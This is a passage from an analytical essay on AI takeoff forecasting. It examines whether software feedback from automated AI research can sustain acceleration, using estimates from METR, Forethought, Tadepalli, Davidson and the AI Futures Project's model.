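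The November evidence allows the same calculation for the latest year. If AI gave no uplift in October 2025, which overstates the change, Cotra's uplift of 10 means a tenfold gain over the year. Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points in that time, so uplift grew by about 8% a point. To reach the 15% threshold, it would have had to grow nearly 60-fold. If labour makes up half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, tenfold labour increases effort only about 3.2 times, and the figure drops to 4% a point. In the staff surveys, uplift rose from a factor of 4 in the spring to 12 in the autumn, over perhaps 14 or 15 points, which is again about 8% a point.

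The November evidence leaves the 9% figure roughly unchanged. AI's help to researchers grew a great deal, but the models also gained many points, and the help per point did not clearly increase. This calculation uses uncertain figures and assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as a point on Epoch AI's. It is still evidence against the simplest extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, that acceleration will compound and lead to superintelligence within a year.

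The threshold is less secure than the estimate, because it depends on r:

| r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.39 | 11% |
| 2.1 | 7% |

An r of 2.1, which follows if software efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort triples, would put the threshold below both 8% and 9% but still above 4%. Someone who thinks that software has been improving very fast, and that chips for experiments matter little, could therefore read the same data as showing a loop that already sustains itself. No value of r in the table supports that reading if compute is given half the weight.

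The loop would also be stronger after full automation, when 1% more software efficiency adds 1% to research labour in Chan and colleagues' equation. The 9% estimate implies that the same gain adds about 0.6% today, and the 4% version implies about 0.3%. Anthropic could therefore fail the test in 2026 and pass it once AI takes over the work that still needs people, provided that r is above 1 and experiments do not hold back the research.

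### Why growth in compute hides the loop's strength

Suppose that software and training compute each provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and that software then sped up enough to double the total. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, with 1.5 coming from software and 0.5 from compute. If the company stopped adding chips, the pace would fall by a quarter, to 1.5, but would still be 50% faster than the old pace.

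Progress would then probably slow further, since experiments also rely on the growing stock of chips. If Anthropic's experiment compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, and compute and labour have equal weight, research labour would have to grow an extra 3.3-fold a year to make up for the lost compute growth. AI might supply that labour for a time by getting better or needing less compute to run, but progress in 2026 cannot show for how long, because compute was still growing.

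Scale-dependent algorithms make the inference harder still. The usual model takes capability to be A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

As long as A is smaller than T, this is the same as the usual model, and doubling the rate of software progress speeds up capability by as much. Once A reaches T, better software doesn't help until the company trains with more compute. If compute stops growing, capability stays at T², no matter how many AI researchers are working.

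A company could therefore see its progress double in 2026 under either equation. Under the first, the loop could continue on a fixed supply of chips if r is high enough, while under the second, faster software research would bring the company to the limit sooner. Real algorithms lie between the two equations.

The acceleration is better evidence about whether extra research labour helps. If AI labour caused even the smaller share of the acceleration that Tadepalli attributes to it, extra labour was still useful at the amounts of compute Anthropic had in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and frontier-size experiments. An elasticity somewhat below 1 is still possible, because a tenfold increase in labour is too small to show where compute would cap progress.

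Comparing estimates of software efficiency at a fixed training-run size with yearly figures for experiment compute would come closer to isolating the feedback loop's effect. If efficiency at that size had improved two or three times as fast as before while experiment compute followed its earlier trend, neither larger training runs nor extra experiments could explain the speedup. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not allow METR to publish them.

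## How the requirement still shapes takeoff when software feedback is strong

If r is above 1, software progress accelerates once AI does all the research. The compute requirement for full automation can still affect how fast progress is when the acceleration starts, how long the acceleration can last and how far software has to improve. These effects depend on why the requirement is high. If AI research itself takes a lot of compute to automate, automated researchers arrive late, when companies have more chips and better software. If AI research is easy to automate but other work is not, they arrive early, and software still has to improve a lot before AI can do the other work.

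### Chips and the pace at the start

In Forethought's simulation of a software explosion, doubling the initial pace makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. The same is true in the example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, where the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, a 100-fold gain takes 16 months and a 10,000-fold gain takes 18. If the first doubling took nine months, the two gains would take 31 and 37 months. Halving the initial pace would therefore add more than a year to either gain, while raising the required gain at the original pace from 100-fold to 10,000-fold adds less than three months.

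A company that needed more compute to automate research would also have more chips when it succeeded. As an illustration, suppose that automating research takes 100 times as much effective compute, and that the company gets there with ten times the chips and software that is ten times as efficient. Under Forethought's median settings, the growth rate of software is proportional to:

L^0.3 × K^0.3 × A^(−0.25)

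L is research labour, K is experiment compute and A is software quality. The last factor reflects ideas getting harder to find, and here it lowers the initial pace by 44%. If each AI researcher needs no more effective compute to run than before, the company can run 100 times as many, and software progress starts 4.5 times as fast. If each needs ten times as much, progress starts 2.2 times as fast. If experiments also have to grow with the company's largest training run, the number of useful experiments doesn't change, and progress starts only 1.1 times as fast. If experiments had to grow in this way and each researcher instead needed 100 times as much effective compute, progress would start at about half the original pace.

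Through this channel, a high threshold for automating research will probably make the subsequent takeoff faster, unless the AI researchers take a great deal of compute to run. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a late takeoff should be extremely fast because vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then.

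A late takeoff may begin with more chips, but the supply may be growing more slowly. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth in compute will slow soon as companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy. If a shortage of experiments holds back research, software progress slows along with the growth in chips. With r at 1.39, effective compute would rise 100-fold in about 1.6 years if compute grew 3.3-fold a year, but would take more than seven years if compute grew 1.3-fold a year. A high requirement that delays takeoff until chip growth has slowed could therefore make takeoff much longer.

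### How much software can still improve

Software progress can accelerate only while there are enough improvements left to find. Forethought estimates the remaining room for improvement partly by comparison with human learning, so each tenfold increase in the physical compute needed to train the first automated researchers adds an order of magnitude to that estimate. Kokotajlo similarly argues that if takeoff comes late, the first methods to reach the threshold may waste a great deal of compute, which would leave AI researchers with plenty to improve.

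But if automated researchers arrive late, people also have more time to find the easy improvements first. Forethought estimated r at about 1.7 in 2025 and lowered it to 1.2 for 2030, assuming that software would improve by three orders of magnitude in between and that each would reduce r by 0.17. If software kept improving at the same rate, an order of magnitude every two years, r would fall to 1 in about 2032. Automated researchers who arrived after that would speed up progress at first, but progress would then slow down.

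The balance between these two effects depends on how the company meets the requirement. Forethought starts with r at 1.7 and software ten orders of magnitude from its limits. If r falls steadily to zero over that distance and AI takes over research after three orders of magnitude of progress, software can improve by about 1.1 more orders of magnitude before r drops below 1. In a second case, the threshold for research is 100 times higher because present methods are twelve orders of magnitude from the limits instead of ten. The table shows how much acceleration remains when research becomes fully automated.

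| How the company meets the higher threshold | r at full automation | Orders of magnitude before r falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the chips | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 times the chips and 10 times the software efficiency | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 times the software efficiency | 0.99 | None |

A high requirement therefore leaves more room for acceleration if developers meet it with more chips, and less if they meet it with better software. These figures assume that r falls linearly, which Forethought says could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. They also assume that a higher requirement means more distant limits. If full automation is harder but the limits are unchanged, there is less room for acceleration in every case.

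Partial automation makes the jump at full automation smaller. Forethought points out that if fully automated research were 30 times as fast as today's, earlier AI might already have made research ten times as fast and found many of the easy improvements. The higher the threshold for full automation, the longer partial automation lasts, and the more progress comes before full automation instead of after it.

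### The distance from AI research to all other work

If only the work outside AI research is harder to automate, AI researchers start with the same chips and software but have to improve the software more. This always makes takeoff longer. The table gives illustrative takeoff lengths, in months, for the earlier example, where AI has just taken over AI research and software must improve either 100-fold or 10,000-fold before AI can do everything else. In the capped rows, progress never exceeds two or six times its initial pace, as might happen if compute for experiments were scarce.

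| | Low requirement (100-fold gain) | High requirement (10,000-fold gain) | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback (r about 1.39) | 16 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Strong feedback, capped at six times the initial pace | 16 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Strong feedback, capped at twice the initial pace | 19 | 34 | 1.8 |
| Weak feedback (r about 0.8) | 53 | 231 | 4.4 |

The high requirement involves twice as many doublings as the low one, so at a constant pace it would take exactly twice as long. A ratio of 1.8 therefore means that the time needed is again almost proportional to the number of doublings. This is because progress reaches the cap of twice the initial pace after only three doublings, and every later doubling takes two and a quarter months. A cap of six times the initial pace has much less effect, because progress doesn't reach it until after the 100-fold gain. The high requirement then takes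 about five months longer than the low one, compared with 15 months longer under the tighter cap.

Both capped rows overstate the effect of software feedback because they assume that the rate of progress stays at the cap after reaching it. With a fixed supply of chips, progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. In a real shortage of experiments, the 10,000-fold gain could take much longer than 34 months.

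The last column also shows how much faster progress would have to start in the high-requirement case to finish as soon as in the low-requirement case. Under strong feedback without a cap, it would have to start about 1.2 times as fast. If automating AI research also takes more compute, the company will have more chips by then, so progress could start faster. The earlier illustration gave starts from 0.6 to 4.5 times as fast, so a high requirement might even shorten takeoff. That is less likely under the tighter cap, which requires a start 1.8 times as fast. A tight cap is most plausible if useful experiments have to match the scale of frontier training runs, and in that case the extra chips made the start at most 1.1 times as fast.

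We can only guess how much lower the requirement is for automating AI research than for other work. The AI Futures Project mainly models AI's ability to do AI research, and it describes the translation from that to general abilities as very rough.

### When some research tasks still need people

AI doesn't have to take over every research task before progress starts to accelerate. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, α, from the amount of work it does on those tasks. If L is the number of human researchers and X is the labour that AI supplies, measured in researchers, total research output is:

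R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, again 0.61. Suppose AI supplies 100 times as much labour as the human staff. If AI can do half the tasks, the formula gives about 5.5 times the output of the staff alone, and if it can do 90%, about 68 times. Research could therefore speed up greatly while people still do a tenth of the tasks.

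Tadepalli uses growth rates to calculate the two returns that must both exceed 1, one for the supply of AI labour (efficiency) and one for the ceiling that human tasks set (capability):

efficiency return = growth of AI efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = (k × s × growth of time horizon) / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

The growth rates are again natural logarithms. AI efficiency grows at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and research effort grows at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Tadepalli bases the growth rate of research effort on staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have risen about 2.4-fold a year.

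The capability return depends on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that to software (s). The remaining input, k, describes how quickly longer tasks become rarer. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses to measure the horizon. At that value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The capability return is then 3.45.

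If the last research tasks have a high requirement, k is low, because more of the work is in very long tasks. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, 0.52, each doubling of the horizon covers only 30% of the remaining work. At the recent pace of horizon growth, AI would take about 19 months to go from doing half of research work to doing 99% of it with the central k, and almost four years with the low one. Harder final tasks could therefore add more than two years to takeoff before full automation.

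Harder final tasks might not prevent the acceleration. With k at 0.52 and everything else unchanged, the capability return is about 1.4, above the efficiency return of 1.07. In Tadepalli's model, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress eventually accelerates, so making the final tasks harder changes the outcome only if it brings the capability return below the efficiency return. The efficiency return is lower in 80% of the simulations. The result therefore depends more on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance than on how hard the final tasks are. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a software explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

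The efficiency return is so close to 1 that lowering it by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model, and the data are much less precise than that. The main estimate of efficiency growth comes from prices of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) between April 2024 and November 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022. The capability estimate also assumes that the share of very long tasks in research can be extrapolated from METR's shorter tasks. If research contains many more very long tasks than this implies, a high requirement for the last tasks could stop the acceleration.

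Tadepalli leaves out both experiment compute and an explosion driven by AI with better research judgment than any person. The model also doesn't describe takeoff after full automation, because people always keep some tasks in the model.

### Why early arrival can go with a fast takeoff

Even if the requirement had no effect on takeoff speed, early full automation would be a sign of a fast takeoff, because strong software feedback makes both more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that half of possible worlds have strong feedback, half have a low requirement, and the two are independent. Takeoff is fast whenever feedback is strong, whatever the requirement. The chance that full automation comes early is 80% with strong feedback and a low requirement, 40% with only one of them, and 10% with neither. Takeoff is then fast in 71% of the worlds where full automation comes early and 35% of those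 where it comes late.

Even in a world where the requirement has no effect on takeoff speed by construction, the two can be correlated among early arrivals. Among these, takeoff is fast in 80% of worlds with a high requirement and 67% of those with a low one, because a high requirement makes an early arrival harder to explain without strong feedback. Looking only at early arrivals could therefore mislead someone into thinking that a high requirement causes fast takeoffs.

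New evidence can also change both forecasts at once. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it has.

He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

- **From capability to research labour.** Better AI adds to the labour that goes into research. Davidson updated most here. AI labour at Anthropic grew quickly while the capability index rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress, much less than he would have expected for so much extra labour.
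- **From research labour to total research effort.** Extra labour has to be useful even if compute doesn't grow with it. Davidson updated only slightly. The report counts against the most extreme bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. It doesn't test his preferred version, in which compute caps progress at several times today's pace, or show how much progress depends on scale-dependent algorithms.
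- **From research effort to capability.** More research has to produce better AI. Some of the faster progress in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, which suggests that improvements were easier to find than he had thought. He made a small update here.

The last of these updates is larger if AI labour caused less of the faster progress, because something else must then explain it. One explanation is that research effort yields more than expected. The alternative, as Davidson notes, is that hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. If Anthropic moved many chips into research, as Tadepalli has argued elsewhere, much of the evidence for a stronger feedback loop disappears, but the evidence for an earlier arrival remains.

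Davidson's update on research labour suggests that the feedback loop is stronger than he previously thought, but it could still be too weak to sustain itself today. The earlier calculation from staff surveys and Cotra's estimate put the gain in labour at about 8% per index point, below the 15% that a self-sustaining loop needs when r is 1. Davidson says the question could go either way.

Other evidence points to an earlier arrival date but doesn't show whether feedback is stronger. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought such an AI would have to manage tasks one year long, rather than three. That lowers the requirement but gives no reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Another reason was that he now expected the time horizon to double every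 4 months instead of every 5.5. Faster doubling could reflect stronger feedback, more compute or a new training method.

### What the AI Futures Project's model shows

The AI Futures Model covers both arrival and takeoff, so it can show how they are related. In its first stage, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in research taste. In the third, it improves itself until it is far better than people at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which includes part of the period before research is fully automated.

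Research taste drives the fastest takeoffs in the model, because better coding helps less and less once experiment compute is scarce. With median settings, improvements in taste alone are not enough to make progress accelerate, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, they speed up at least as much as in the group's earlier AI 2027 forecast, where each took about 70% as long as the one before.

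Among the simulations in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027, this last figure rises from 17% to 35%, so early arrival is correlated with stronger feedback in the model. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons: some settings increase the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding, and the forecasters deliberately correlated the settings for how fast coding and research taste improve. Neither reason involves a low requirement causing a fast takeoff. The second is an assumption, so the model isn't independent evidence for the correlation it produces.

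Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right, because of the compute and inefficient methods he would expect in a late takeoff. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, thinks the model's takeoffs are too slow. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because AI researchers could switch to work that needs fewer experiments. Most of the adjustment applies to takeoffs of one to three years, which are long enough for hardware feedback to help.

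The model's arrival dates are much less stable than this suggests. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one setting could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier as AI improves, so it largely determines how much effective compute automated coding requires.

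*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a way to set the requirement from how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version assumes that the speed-up, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 when coding is fully automated. The speed-up minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. In the full model, the forecasters enter the current speed-up and its growth rate, and the model calculates the required effective compute. Rapid growth in the speed-up therefore lowers the estimated requirement, although a forecaster might also read it as a sign of strong feedback.

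The same update made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower. The model had previously let companies use software improvements immediately, without first training a new system on them. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, including the training run reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would prevent a takeoff from automated coding to expert-level AI in under six months.

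METR's November report then gave a result that the model had considered unlikely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive settings had given less than a 4% chance of progress that fast. They now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, and they estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

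The earlier date for automated research doesn't depend on continued acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line and got July or September 2027. They also kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

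Selecting simulations in this way moves the forecasts for arrival and takeoff together. If the model rarely produced a speed-up of 1.7 times, the few simulations that did will tend to have unusually strong effects from automation, and most of those effects continue after AI takes over research. The selected simulations are therefore likely to show fast takeoffs whatever the requirement. But the selection is reliable only if the model is right about what caused the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. If the real cause was extra chips for research, or a training method with large early gains, the selected simulations would include strong feedback that doesn't exist in reality.
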